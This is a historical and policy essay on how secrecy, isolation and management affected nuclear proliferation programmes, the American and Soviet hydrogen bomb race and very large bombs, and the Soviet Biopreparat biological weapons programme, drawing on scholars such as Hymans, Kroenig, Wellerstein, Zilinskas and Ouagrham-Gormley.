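Export controls also lose their effect if countries can make the equipment themselves. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, R. Scott Kemp (2014) studied the history of gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, in twenty countries. Kemp is a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had advised the State Department on nonproliferation.

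Kemp's main finding, as reported in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), was that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". He thought many or most developing countries could now find such resources. In his view, access to technology stopped being a barrier in the 1970s and 1980s, because national industries improved while the technology needed for a bomb stayed the same. According to MIT News, he also found that existing nonproliferation policies would not have stopped past cases of centrifuge development. He therefore suggested that governments may have to focus on why countries want the bomb.

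Kemp's 14 successes are centrifuge programmes, and building centrifuges is an earlier stage than building a bomb. At least four of these countries had not built a bomb when he wrote, since only ten countries had ever done so. His study shows that a determined country can probably get past one major technical barrier on its own, but it doesn't show how long the rest of the work takes.

### Why later programmes took longer

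In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans listed 17 programmes in which a government had clearly decided to build a bomb, and counted the years until each one succeeded or gave up. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average, but only three of the ten that began later did, after about 17 years. If technology had been the main obstacle, the later programmes should have been faster.

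The table combines Hymans's timelines for those ten with Kroenig's record of who received sensitive assistance.

| Country | Programme began | Sensitive assistance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | 1970 | from 1997 | gave up after 33 years |
| South Korea | 1970 | none | gave up after 8 years |
| Pakistan | 1972 | from 1974 | bomb after 18 years |
| South Africa | 1974 | none | bomb after 5 years |
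| Yugoslavia | 1974 | none | gave up after 13 years |
| Brazil | 1978 | from 1979 | gave up after 12 years |
| North Korea | 1980 | from 1997 | bomb after 29 years |
| Iraq | 1982 | from 1976 | gave up after 9 years |
| Iran | 1985 | from some point in 1984–1995 | uncertain after 26 years |
| Syria | 2001 | none | gave up after 6 years |

Excluding Iran, two of the five countries that received assistance succeeded, compared with one of the four that received none. These numbers are too small to show whether assistance matters.

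The 17-year average also rests on only three programmes, which took 5, 18 and 29 years. Without North Korea's 29 years, it would be 11.5. South Africa took five years, as quick as the early nuclear powers, though by MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates it took eight. There have been unconfirmed reports that Israel helped South Africa, and several of the South African laboratory heads had trained in the United States.

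The contrast in success rates depends partly on which programmes count and when they ended. Hymans's list leaves out the wartime projects in Germany and Japan. Counting them would lower the early success rate from seven out of seven to seven out of nine, though leaving them out is defensible because neither government fully committed itself to a bomb. Among the later failures, war ended Iraq's programme after nine years, and an Israeli air strike hit Syria's suspected reactor after six. China, India and Israel needed at least nine years to succeed, so some of the failures may have been slow programmes that outsiders interrupted.

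Hymans blames bad management for most of the slowdown. He argues that scientists in the early programmes, even under Stalin, had enough control over their work to base decisions on expert judgement. Many later programmes were in countries whose leaders faced few institutional limits. These leaders could easily interfere in technical decisions and promote loyal people over competent ones, and the more they wanted a bomb, the more they interfered. China also had such a leader, but Nie Rongzhen, who ran its weapons research, protected his experts from politics.

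Hymans finds several other explanations for the slowdown inadequate. Inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s, by which time the slowdown was obvious. The countries that failed had higher average incomes per person than those that succeeded. Most later entrants had already run a research reactor, unlike the first nuclear powers.

A 2013 review published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute, agreed that his cases show the value of good management, but noted that he was trying to prove a much broader theory. Hindsight is also a problem, because any failed programme is likely to look badly run.

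Bad management and isolation can make each other worse. Hymans describes an earlier case in which Argentina's president, Juan Perón, gave the Austrian physicist Ronald Richter a secret laboratory on a remote island. Perón then announced that Richter had achieved controlled nuclear fusion, but Richter had misread his experiment. Richter had no peer-reviewed publications, and Perón had bypassed Argentina's own physicists, who might have found the mistake much earlier.

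### Pakistan, Iraq and North Korea

Pakistan had a great deal of foreign help. Khan learned about enrichment while working for a European company in the Netherlands, France helped with a plant for separating plutonium, and China supplied enrichment technology. Dennis, relying on news reports, writes that in 1982 China also gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb and enough enriched uranium for two. Kroenig accepts 1990, eight years later, as the date of Pakistan's first weapon.

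Dennis thinks the Chinese gift did little to speed Pakistan up, because its engineers still had to learn how to build the device. MacKenzie and Spinardi report an American official's similar remark that having the recipe does not guarantee a cake at the first attempt. But Kroenig believes Pakistan would have had great difficulty producing a design without China. These views are compatible if Chinese help made success more likely without making it much quicker. Pakistan may also have taken less than eight years to master the blueprints, since it had to produce its own material as well, and the date of its first bomb is uncertain.

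Iraq's failure fits Hymans's explanation better than Kroenig's. Iraq had money, computers, a large technical workforce and a thorough collection of the open literature. Foreign suppliers also sold it much of the equipment it needed, although governments intercepted some orders. Yet between 1981 and 1991 it tried several ways of enriching uranium and produced only tiny amounts, none of it weapons-grade. Hymans blames Saddam Hussein's distrustful and domineering leadership, along with heavy dependence on unreliable suppliers. A lack of tacit knowledge could also explain the failure, but it is hard to distinguish from bad management because badly managed teams also learn slowly from experience.

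North Korea took longer than any other country that succeeded, but its 29 years are a poor measure of how long isolation delayed it. Pakistani help began 17 years into the programme. North Korea also froze its plutonium production from 1994 to 2002 under an agreement with the United States, so up to eight of the 29 years were due more to diplomacy than to missing knowledge. Hymans ends the count at the 2009 test because he considers the 2006 test a failure, while Kroenig ends it in 2006. North Korea at least shows that a poor and isolated country can eventually build a bomb if its government keeps trying.

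### How much of the delay was lost information

Successful programmes that began after 1970 took about ten years longer on average than earlier ones. Losing access to foreign information probably accounts for a small part of that difference. The Nth Country Experiment suggests that lacking a foreign design delays a competent team by no more than about three years. Pakistan had a working design and still took several years to build a bomb.

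A lack of skill probably slows a programme more than a lack of documents, but none of these studies quantifies this. When China supplied Pakistan with enrichment technology, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully operational. Help of this kind passes on tacit knowledge as well as equipment, so Kroenig's data cannot separate their effects.

Losing foreign equipment lengthens the construction time, C in the delay formula, while losing foreign information and skill slows the research. If Kemp is right, the delay from losing equipment has been shrinking since the 1970s as more countries have become able to make their own. Sanctions and intercepted orders can still add time, particularly for a country that relies on foreign suppliers, as Iraq did.

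The effects of weak commitment are easy to mistake for those of isolation, because a neglected programme also makes little progress. Hymans tried to exclude half-hearted programmes by counting only those that a country's leaders had clearly decided to pursue, but leaders can later withdraw their support. He thinks Saddam, for example, had largely given up on his nuclear scientists by the time he invaded Kuwait in 1990.

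Iran's delay has so many possible causes that nobody can say how much comes from lost exchange. Foreign Policy In Focus' *When Nuclear Weapons Programs Fail to Ripen* lists international monitoring, sabotaged components, the killing of scientists, sanctions and a shrinking black market, as well as Hymans's argument about management. Some of these measures may have strengthened the programme. Hymans notes that after a young Iranian chemical engineer was killed, many students at Iran's top universities reportedly switched to nuclear physics and engineering. He also writes that Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor made Iraq's scientists enthusiastic about building a weapon.

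## Very large bombs from closed American and Soviet laboratories

By 1950 the United States and the Soviet Union had each produced an atomic bomb at a closed laboratory, the Americans at Los Alamos and the Soviets at Arzamas-16, in the town of Sarov. Both laboratories had the experienced staff and factories that later programmes struggled to create. But neither could consult the other, and the Americans had also ended most exchange with Britain. Within twelve years the Soviet Union had tested a bomb about 2,500 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Nagasaki, and American scientists had proposed one 200 times as powerful as the Soviet bomb.

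An atomic bomb uses fission alone, while a hydrogen, or thermonuclear, bomb uses a fission explosion to make light atoms fuse, which can release far more energy. A bomb's yield is the energy it releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT and a megaton is a million. The Nagasaki bomb yielded about 20 kilotons, so one megaton equals about 50 bombs of that size.

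### Three years between the same two ideas

Scientists at Los Alamos were doing calculations for a 100-megaton bomb by October 1944, before they had finished an atomic bomb, according to *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021). They didn't know how to build one that large. When President Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb in January 1950, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test, the laboratory was still pursuing an approach of Edward Teller's that did not seem to work. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found one that worked in the spring of 1951. The Americans tested it in November 1952 with a device that yielded 10 megatons but weighed some 80 tons. In March 1954 they tested a more compact version, which yielded 15 megatons, much more than its designers had expected.

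Soviet scientists pursued their own version of Teller's unsuccessful approach and also developed the Sloika, a bomb of their own design that they tested in August 1953. It yielded 400 kilotons and an aircraft could carry it, but it was hard to make much more powerful. They reached an idea equivalent to Teller and Ulam's in early 1954 and tested it in November 1955 with a bomb that yielded 1.6 megatons.

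Historians date the Soviet hydrogen bomb to either 1953 or 1955. The Nuclear Museum reports that an American panel under Hans Bethe denied that the Sloika, tested in 1953, was a "true" hydrogen bomb, because fusion supplied no more than a fifth of its energy. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, reply that the American device of 1952 got the same proportion of its energy from fusion. They also think that work on the Sloika, which Americans dismissed as a dead end, helped Soviet scientists reach the better design.

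Measured by their 1955 test, the Soviets were three years behind the Americans, almost entirely because they had the idea later. The Americans took about 20 months to go from idea to test. The Soviets took about 22, and they tested a bomb that a plane could drop. Isolation does not seem to have slowed Soviet engineering much once the scientists knew what to build.

### Spies, fallout or independent rediscovery

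Before either country had tested a hydrogen bomb, Americans were already arguing about whether the Soviets had stolen the design. The spy Klaus Fuchs had known about the American work up to 1946. In 1952 Bethe wrote to the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission that this early work had been wrong on every important point, so the Soviets would have failed too if they had relied on it. Teller replied that the early ideas were closer to the successful one than Bethe admitted, and that Fuchs might have revealed a principle that later proved central.

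Both men had something at stake. J. Robert Oppenheimer and others who had opposed a crash programme looked reckless if Fuchs had given the Soviets a head start, but sensibly cautious if he had given them a dead end.

Archives opened after the Cold War mostly support Bethe. German Goncharov, a physicist at Arzamas-16, used papers from the Russian presidential archive that foreign scholars cannot see. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* summarises Goncharov's findings that intelligence from the United States first interested the Soviets in the hydrogen bomb, and that Fuchs did pass on the principle that worried Teller. But Soviet scientists did not see its importance in the late 1940s, and neither did Teller and Ulam until about March 1951. The Soviets kept trying to make Teller's old approach work until early 1954, almost three years after the Americans had found a better one.

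The leak may therefore have wasted some of the Soviets' time as well as saving them some. British scientists had brought home the same failed approach from Los Alamos in 1946, so scientists in three countries spent time on a mistake made in one laboratory. Nobody outside Los Alamos could learn that the Americans had changed their minds about it.

Fallout is another possible source. Hirsch and Mathews, in a 1990 article now on the website of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), argued that the Soviets may well have learned the essential secret from debris of the American test of 1952, as they said British scientists had from debris of the Soviet test of 1955. Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush had wanted to delay the 1952 test partly because they feared such a leak.

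Soviet designers Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov responded to the article in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (1996). Goncharov also found evidence that the Soviets learned nothing of interest from the 1952 American test. The dates support him, since the first known Soviet record of the new idea is a memo of January 1954, 14 months after the test, and the Soviets were still working on the old approach around then. They would probably have changed approach sooner if debris from the test had revealed the idea.

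A third theory is that an unidentified spy at Los Alamos gave the idea away. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman made this claim in a book, and Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008) noted that historians found the case sketchy but worth investigating. Wellerstein and Geist reject the theory, noting that even after the Soviets had their own design, they were unsure whether American bombs worked the same way. The Soviet security services also had good reason to claim credit, since Andrei Sakharov, the physicist most closely associated with the bomb, later became a famous dissident.

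Russian witnesses are not neutral either. In *Soviet scientists speak out*, Yuli Khariton and Yuri Smirnov wholly reject the KGB's claim that espionage rather than science produced the Soviet bomb. They were defending their own profession, and they overstated their case for the atomic bomb, since the first Soviet one copied an American design. Independent rediscovery best explains the evidence now available on the hydrogen bomb, but the Soviets did have Fuchs's reports, and they repeatedly learned from American decisions and tests that the work was urgent.

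### The test of 30 October 1961

On 10 July 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called his nuclear scientists to the Kremlin and told them that testing would resume that autumn, after a pause of almost three years. Sakharov objected that the country didn't need more tests, and Khrushchev angrily told him to leave politics to politicians. Somebody suggested a 100-megaton bomb, and Khrushchev seized on the idea.

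Khrushchev's reasons were political. He was confronting the West over Berlin, the United States had many times more nuclear weapons, and he had hardly any missiles that could reach it. Viktor Adamskii and Smirnov, who both worked on the bomb, wrote for the Cold War International History Project (1994) that its main purpose was intimidation and that it "was never a weapon". The Soviet government announced the test and its expected yield in advance, which put pressure on the designers because everyone would notice a failure.

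They started in mid-July and completed their final report on 24 October. Six days later a plane dropped the bomb over Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic island. It yielded about 50 megatons, roughly a tenth of the combined yield of all nuclear tests ever held. The bomb could have yielded 100, but Sakharov had reduced its power to limit the fallout. He had calculated in 1958 that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would cause about 6,600 early deaths worldwide over 8,000 years.

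The laboratory took only three and a half months to produce a bomb of unprecedented size, but it already had much of what it needed. In late 1955 Avraamii Zavenyagin, a minister in charge of the nuclear programme, had proposed a bomb of many tens of megatons. Soviet scientists had one ready by the autumn of 1956. Officials postponed the test because nobody could reliably predict its effects, and after Zavenyagin died the government had the bomb dismantled. Workers kept the enormous outer casing, which had been very difficult to manufacture, and the designers reused it in 1961.

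Meanwhile, two physicists at Arzamas-16, Yuri Trutnev and Yuri Babaev, had developed a more efficient hydrogen bomb design, which the Soviets tested in February 1958. The design made the 1961 bomb more than twice as powerful as the abandoned one at the same size and weight. The work of those three and a half months therefore built on almost six years of preparation, though the designers had not spent all of it on very large bombs.

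Soviet designers later recalled reading speculation in the foreign press in May 1960 about bombs of a thousand megatons or more. The reports gave them no technical help, but prompted Sakharov and others to immediately try to work out whether such bombs were plausible. They arrived at the scheme they used the following year.

### The American plans for larger bombs

In July 1954 Teller told the AEC's scientific advisers that Livermore, the weapons laboratory he had helped to promote, was working on two bomb designs, Gnomon and Sundial. Gnomon would yield 1,000 megatons and Sundial 10,000, or 200 times the yield of the later Soviet test. A 1963 study suggested that a bomb of Sundial's size could start fires across an area as large as France.

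The advisers were shocked, and one said it would contaminate the Earth. The physicist I. I. Rabi suspected an "advertising stunt", but Livermore kept working on Gnomon for several years. By March 1955 its staff had written at least 40 reports on it. They planned to test a prototype in 1956 but never did. Government censors have blacked out nearly every word of the reports that Wellerstein obtained, so outsiders cannot judge whether either bomb would have worked.

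The armed forces wanted something smaller, though still enormous by any other standard. The table lists the main bombs and proposals that Wellerstein describes. (In American jargon, as he explains in *The possibility of bigger bangs* (2021), "very high" yield meant more than 50 megatons.)

| Date | Country | Yield (megatons) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 | United States | 10 | Tested, but too heavy to use |
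| 1954 | United States | 15 | Tested |
| 1954 | United States | 1,000 and 10,000 | Studied, never built |
| 1956 | Soviet Union | probably 20–30 | Built, never tested, dismantled |
| 1957 | United States | 60 | Air Force request, never built |
| Late 1950s | United States | about 25 | Entered service, the largest American bomb to do so |
| 1961 | Soviet Union | 100 | Tested at 50 |
| 1963 | United States | 50 or more | Formal requirement, never built |

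The White House publicly dismissed the Soviet test as a political act with no military value. Twelve days before the test, the AEC had privately told President Kennedy that the United States could have a 100-megaton bomb within six months to a year if he gave the work the highest priority. But by April 1963 the AEC estimated that a 50-megaton bomb for regular service would not be ready until 1966, even if work started at once. The Soviets had needed only one bomb that worked once, so the two countries' timetables do not show which was more capable.

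### Rivals inside the same secret

Both governments created a second weapons laboratory, which gave weapons scientists peers who were allowed to know their secrets and had a motive to find fault with their work. The Americans opened Livermore in 1952. By 1956 its Soviet equivalent, Chelyabinsk-70, was doing the design calculations for the very large bomb that the Soviet government later dismantled.

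The American laboratories gave their government different estimates for a 100-megaton bomb. In December 1962 Los Alamos said it would need three years to build one weighing 30,000 pounds. Livermore said it could scale up an existing weapon in one year, at two thirds of that weight. The following April, the AEC estimated that the first production bomb would be ready in 1966, which was closer to the Los Alamos estimate.

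In the Soviet Union, Lev Feoktistov of Chelyabinsk-70 looked at the 1961 design afterwards and was disappointed to find mainly an increase in size and weight. Its designers disagreed and said many things could have gone wrong. The more useful criticism came shortly before the test, when Sakharov's own colleague Evsei Rabinovich concluded that the bomb would not work as planned. Sakharov thought Rabinovich was mistaken but could not prove it mathematically, so he changed the design to leave less room for error. The staff made the changes only days before the explosion.

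In both countries the central discovery came from the older laboratory. Teller and Ulam had their idea a year before Livermore opened, and the Soviet idea came from Sakharov and his colleagues at Arzamas-16. The second laboratories later helped improve designs that scientists already understood. But their staff had trained in the same programmes and read the same secret reports, so they could easily share the older laboratories' mistakes.

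Competition also gave laboratories a reason to propose weapons that nobody needed. When Teller presented Sundial, Livermore was two years old and had to distinguish itself from Los Alamos, which may be why Rabi thought the proposal was advertising. The useful criticism of Sundial came from advisers who worked for neither laboratory.

### Why bombs stopped growing

Lack of knowledge did not stop bombs from growing beyond 50 or 100 megatons. The Soviet designers wrote in their final report that a successful test would open the way to "a device of practically unlimited power". In the late 1950s, Livermore had assured the Air Force that it could supply a 60-megaton bomb without testing it. Such assurances are less convincing for Sundial, which was far beyond anything anyone had tried.

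The military argument against very large bombs was that they waste energy. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the yield, and the area grows with the square of the distance:

Damaged area ∝ yield^(2/3)

A bomb with ten times the yield therefore damages about 4.6 times the area but weighs roughly ten times as much. Ten 10-megaton bombs weigh about as much as one 100-megaton bomb, but together they can damage more than twice the area, and the enemy has to stop all ten. Fire spreads further than this formula suggests, which makes the large bomb's disadvantage somewhat smaller.

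Some in the armed forces did not accept the argument. Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, made the 60-megaton bomb its top priority in 1957. Curtis LeMay, its former commander, still wanted a 100-megaton bomb in 1963, and the Defense Department privately thought that very large bombs were much better at destroying deep bunkers. But a scientist at Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, reported in 1962 that the military would like a few such bombs "even though no known targets justify such weapons".

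Delivery was a more definite limit. The 1961 bomb was too big to fit inside its aircraft, so engineers cut away part of the fuselage and left more than half of the bomb hanging outside. The AEC's simplest option, an enlarged version of an existing American bomb, would have yielded 50 megatons, or perhaps 65, and was about as big as a B-52 could hold. Missiles could carry much less. Once both countries relied on missiles, and later put several warheads on each one, they had no obvious use for a very heavy bomb.

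Political leaders had refused large bombs several times before the test ban. In 1957 an AEC commissioner, Thomas Murray, asked President Eisenhower whether the 60-megaton bomb was morally acceptable. The resulting study advised against the bomb, mainly because officials expected bad publicity. Eisenhower then limited the total yield of the 1958 test series to 15 megatons, which ruled out testing it. In April 1959 the Air Force put off a decision on a 1,000-megaton bomb, partly because its radioactivity might spread beyond the enemy's borders.

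The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 made a new generation of very large bombs much harder to develop, because it banned tests in the atmosphere and no practical hole could contain such large explosions. But it did not forbid building the bombs, and LeMay accepted the AEC's assurance that a 50-megaton bomb needed no further tests. The United States also spent years preparing to test very large bombs at short notice in case the Soviets broke the treaty, yet it never built one.

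The best explanation for why neither country deployed such bombs is that they had limited use and were hard to deliver. The United States did not test one in the 1950s because its political leaders refused its generals' requests. The treaty then made these decisions hard to reverse. Total destructive power kept growing after individual bombs had stopped getting larger. The American stockpile reached about 20,000 megatons in 1960, twice the yield of Sundial, spread over many thousands of weapons.

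### What a mature laboratory could lose

Losing foreign exchange should hardly delay a mature weapons laboratory when the work extends what its scientists already know. If isolation cut Soviet research speed in 1961 to 70% of what it would have been with exchange, then exchange would have saved the designers about one month of the three and a half they took. They already had the people, the test site and a proven design, and their government gave them whatever priority they needed.

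The delay could be much longer if the laboratory needs a new idea. Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb began by 1948 but did not produce the right approach until early 1954. If research had moved at the same speed, exchange would have saved almost two of those six years. Frank conversation with the Americans after March 1951 could have saved nearly three. A second laboratory might also have helped, though the Americans made their own discovery without one.

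These estimates of what exchange would have added do not measure how much a cutoff slowed the work, because Soviet designers never had open foreign contact over hydrogen bombs and Los Alamos lost its contact with British scientists in 1946, five years before it found a workable design. Both laboratories had also recruited scientists who trained before secrecy closed the field. A laboratory isolated for several decades would have to replace them with its own students, and the twelve years from 1949 to 1961 are too short to show how well that works.

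## The Soviet biological weapons programme and its lag in genetics

Unlike the physicists who built the Soviet hydrogen bomb, Soviet biologists worked in a field that their government did not protect. From the 1930s until 1964 the country's leaders supported Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics and worked with the secret police to crush his opponents. When the government decided in about 1971 to build biological weapons using genetic engineering, the deliberate alteration of an organism's genes, few Soviet microbiologists understood the science behind it.

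To catch up, the Soviet Union then created a secret research organisation with tens of thousands of staff. Its scientists could read published foreign research, but very few could meet the people who did it. The Soviet scientists were also largely forbidden to talk to one another.

### Three decades without genetics

The Red Army began its biological weapons programme in 1928. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) divides the programme into two generations. The first relied on diseases found in nature, and the second, from about 1972, tried to improve on them through genetic engineering. Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas published the standard history of the programme in 2012.

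Political control hurt the programme before Lysenko's ideas did. Stalin purged its founder, Yakov Fishman, in 1937, along with many able microbiologists. The secret police arrested others to get their expertise cheaply and put them to work in prison laboratories. Some chose to stay on after their release. At the end of the Second World War the Soviets captured members of Japan's biological weapons unit, and Zilinskas thinks the practical information they supplied did the most to revive the programme.

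Lysenko won Stalin's support by claiming, with doctored data, that a seed treatment called vernalisation would double or triple harvests. Nikita Khrushchev also believed in him. During what biologists came to call the "lost generation of genetics", the government banned the teaching of Mendel's theory of inheritance and Darwin's theory of natural selection. The Soviet government, not a foreign power, cut its biologists off from foreign genetics by forbidding them to teach or use it.

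Directors of some chemistry and physics institutes hired a few geneticists under false pretences, so that they could keep working in secret. This was presumably possible because the state needed physicists too much to check their staff lists closely. The Institute of Molecular Genetics, later one of the country's leading centres for biology, grew out of the atomic energy institute named after the bomb physicist Igor Kurchatov.

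The government turned against Lysenko's doctrine after Khrushchev fell in 1964, but many of Lysenko's followers kept their senior posts. The Communist Party controlled scientific appointments through a list of positions that required a party committee's approval, from president of the Academy of Sciences to institute librarian. With such a system, a government can impose a bad doctrine faster than it can train geneticists.

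### How far behind the Soviets were

Zilinskas writes that in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists did not understand molecular biology, the study of how genes and other molecules work in living things, and knew even less about applying genetic engineering. Carus (2014), in *Book Review The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, agrees that at the end of the 1960s the Soviets lacked the skill needed for advanced biological weapons. Neither gives the size of the gap in years.

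The time needed to train scientists gives a rough estimate of the lag. A student who entered university when the ban ended in 1964 would have graduated in about 1969. If it then took ten years to become an experienced research leader, as Dennis says it does for American nuclear weapons designers, the first normally trained leaders would have been ready in about 1979, eight years after the decision to use genetic engineering. This estimate is probably too high, because the programme could also draw on geneticists who had worked in hiding and chemists who had moved into biology.

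News of foreign discoveries arrived much faster than that. Aleksandr Baev, a prominent Soviet biochemist, recalled that a November 1969 paper in *Nature* on the isolation of a group of bacterial genes had caught his attention, as had a report that the American Congress was giving geneticists $10 million in its 1971 budget. He began preparing his own research before American scientists did the 1972 and 1973 experiments that founded genetic engineering. In 1972 he helped set up the first Soviet laboratory for the molecular biology and genetics of microorganisms.

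Baev could see from a journal and a budget report where biology was heading, so the Soviet Union started work on genetic engineering at almost the same time as the West, but with far fewer people who could do it.

### Ovchinnikov's case for a weapon

The old biological weapons programme achieved so little in the late 1960s that the military considered closing it, according to Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked in the new one. Zilinskas gives two probable reasons: senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological ones unnecessary, and Lysenko's influence had made applied microbiology unproductive.

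Yuri Ovchinnikov did the most to save Soviet biology. He was a biochemist with many contacts in the West, a rising member of the Communist Party and, by the early 1970s, one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. He had trained in chemistry, which may have spared him the worst of Lysenko's influence. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov feared that Soviet biology would fall hopelessly behind and concluded that only a military programme would get money quickly. Former weapons scientists credited him with saying that nobody at the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though he may never have said this. Several of these scientists also said that he had no personal interest in weapons and wanted the power to distribute research funds.

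Vladimir Pasechnik, who in 1989 became the first scientist to defect from the programme, said Ovchinnikov had set out the military case in a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971. Pasechnik had not read it and knew of it only from friends. He said it was modelled on a physicist's 1938 memorandum to Stalin about nuclear weapons, but that date is doubtful because Hahn and Strassmann did not discover fission until December of that year.

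Ovchinnikov also needed the support of the General Staff, the military's planning body, where General Yefim Smirnov was the main advocate of biological weapons. In 1971 a top secret decree gave priority to military biotechnology. A decree in 1974 promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. The weapons programme was thus partly a way to rebuild a science that the state had badly damaged.

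In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing these weapons. The new programme violated the convention from the day it came into force in 1975.

### Biopreparat

The government set up Biopreparat, the organisation at the centre of the new programme, in April 1974 after two secret decrees. It presented itself as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines, but the defence ministry funded and supervised it, and its first director was a general.

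*Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) gives the most detailed recent account of the programme's size. Smithson has visited 16 Soviet weapons facilities and interviewed more than 100 of their scientists, but she takes many of her figures from a memoir by Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, who left for the United States in 1992.

| Part of the programme | Facilities | Staff in weapons work |
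|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | just under 40 | about 30,000 |
| Defence ministry | about 12 | about 15,000 |
| Agriculture ministry | 6 | about 10,000 |
| Health ministry | about 12 | not given |
| Academy of Sciences | 5 | not given |
| Whole programme, as stated | 40–50 | about 65,000 |

The separate entries add up to more than 70 facilities, well above the stated total. Some of the institutes may have done too little weapons work to be included in that total. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports nearly 50 institutes and plants working under civilian cover, plus five military ones. Outsiders can be confident that the programme was huge, but they don't know its exact size.

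Biopreparat's civilian cover was convincing because much of it was true. Many of its plants also made veterinary and pharmaceutical products for sale at home and abroad, and by the late 1980s it controlled the country's production of vaccines and antibiotics. It drew on factories the government had designed in the 1950s to switch from civilian to military work in wartime, and it took over key staff from a military design bureau. Most of its resources were domestic, but the trade ministry secretly bought equipment for it, and the KGB obtained research materials abroad.

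The best graduates of the country's top universities did much of the research. Most accepted what sounded like ordinary jobs studying viruses or bacteria, and learned only later that the research was for weapons. Smithson reports that one was sick within minutes of being told. They were well paid and had access to special shops and holiday resorts, but many felt that they could not safely resign. Biopreparat therefore had no difficulty attracting clever young people, but it was shorter of older scientists with enough experience in this kind of genetics to teach it.

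### Reading about the West without talking to it

The programme's leaders followed foreign publications closely. A long interview study of Soviet military planners, which Zilinskas uses, found that the agencies in charge of weapons development often preferred copying foreign technology to supporting research at home. In 1977 two retired Soviet generals cited American defence budget documents from 1963 and 1970 as evidence that the United States was working on genetic weapons.

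Only a few of the most trusted weapons scientists could travel abroad. Ovchinnikov and Baev could keep up with world science because they held senior posts in the Academy of Sciences, but a young researcher in a closed town had to rely on journals. Genetic engineering was so new in the 1970s that many of its techniques probably still depended on tacit knowledge, which journals could not supply. Zilinskas and Smithson do not say how much the travel restrictions delayed the programme.

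Reading foreign research without talking to foreign scientists also led the Soviets to believe, wrongly, that the United States was still making biological weapons. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, and the army had destroyed its stocks in front of journalists. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured a former American weapons laboratory that was becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that the visit was superficial. The weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed all remembered KGB officers telling them in briefings that the American programme was continuing.

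Zilinskas thinks that American publications strengthened this belief. In 1970 a journal of the US Army's staff college printed a speculative article about future biological weapons. A similar Soviet journal would rarely have published such an article without official approval, so Soviet officers probably assumed that the American government had approved it. Zilinskas also cites the generals' 1977 article, but it appeared about six years after the 1971 decision, too late to influence it.

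Some of the deception was deliberate. Senior intelligence officers almost certainly knew that the American programme had ended, but military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals to get money. A few open conversations with American scientists might have corrected the error lower down the hierarchy, but people at the top had reasons to maintain it. The error helped to start a one-sided arms race and did not slow Soviet research.

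### Secrecy inside the programme

Compartmentalisation means staff know only about their own part of a project. Most weapons programmes use it, but the Soviet biological programme took it to extremes. It had a higher security classification than the nuclear programme, because by 1975 its existence breached international law. Only a few people knew about it, even on the General Staff.

Smithson describes four levels of access. At the first, new scientists were told not to speak to colleagues in neighbouring laboratories, which they found strange. At the second, officials told them that their work would help defend the country against American biological weapons. At the third, they learned that the work was offensive, and at the fourth they were given details of particular weapons and some of the links between them. Few people knew everything their own institute did, let alone the programme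 as a whole.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist who has interviewed many former Soviet and American weapons scientists, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) that a covert programme limits the spread of knowledge more than an open one does. In a later chapter for *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (Paxton, 2024), she writes that when secrecy prevents teams from talking to each other, knowledge stays with the people who created it. Mistakes made at one stage are then discovered only at the next, when they take longer to correct.

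Her best example is a transfer between two Soviet institutes. The government asked Vector, a Biopreparat institute in Siberia, to take over a production process from a military institute at Zagorsk, near Moscow. Vector's virologists were experienced but could not do it alone. Scientists from Zagorsk came to train them, and the work still took five years.

Both institutes were in the same country and answered to the same government, so foreign isolation cannot explain those five years. Secrecy may not explain all of that time either. The Vector staff had to learn techniques that civilian virologists never use and adapt the process to different equipment, which would have taken time even in an open programme.

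Central planning made the problem worse. Soviet managers in every industry had learned to falsify their figures when they could not meet their targets. Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, finds that staff in the weapons programme also sometimes faked results, and that they concentrated on following the correct procedure. Compartmentalisation must have made faking easier, since few outsiders had enough access to check the results.

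In a discussion of the book, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), Hymans challenged this account by asking how the Soviet programme achieved anything at all if it was so badly organised. Ouagrham-Gormley credits the country's long tradition of research on infectious disease. Hymans suggests instead that the programme's size, and the fragmentation that kept scientists from helping each other, may also have protected them, because officials in Moscow could not interfere everywhere at once. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the history of the geneticists who survived Lysenko in physics institutes, where his supporters did not find them.

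### What the programme achieved

Ouagrham-Gormley writes that in about 60 years, and at a cost of billions of dollars, the Soviet programme made weapons from already familiar diseases. She writes that it failed to develop new engineered pathogens, the main goal of its last 20 years, and failed to build a ballistic missile warhead that could carry them.

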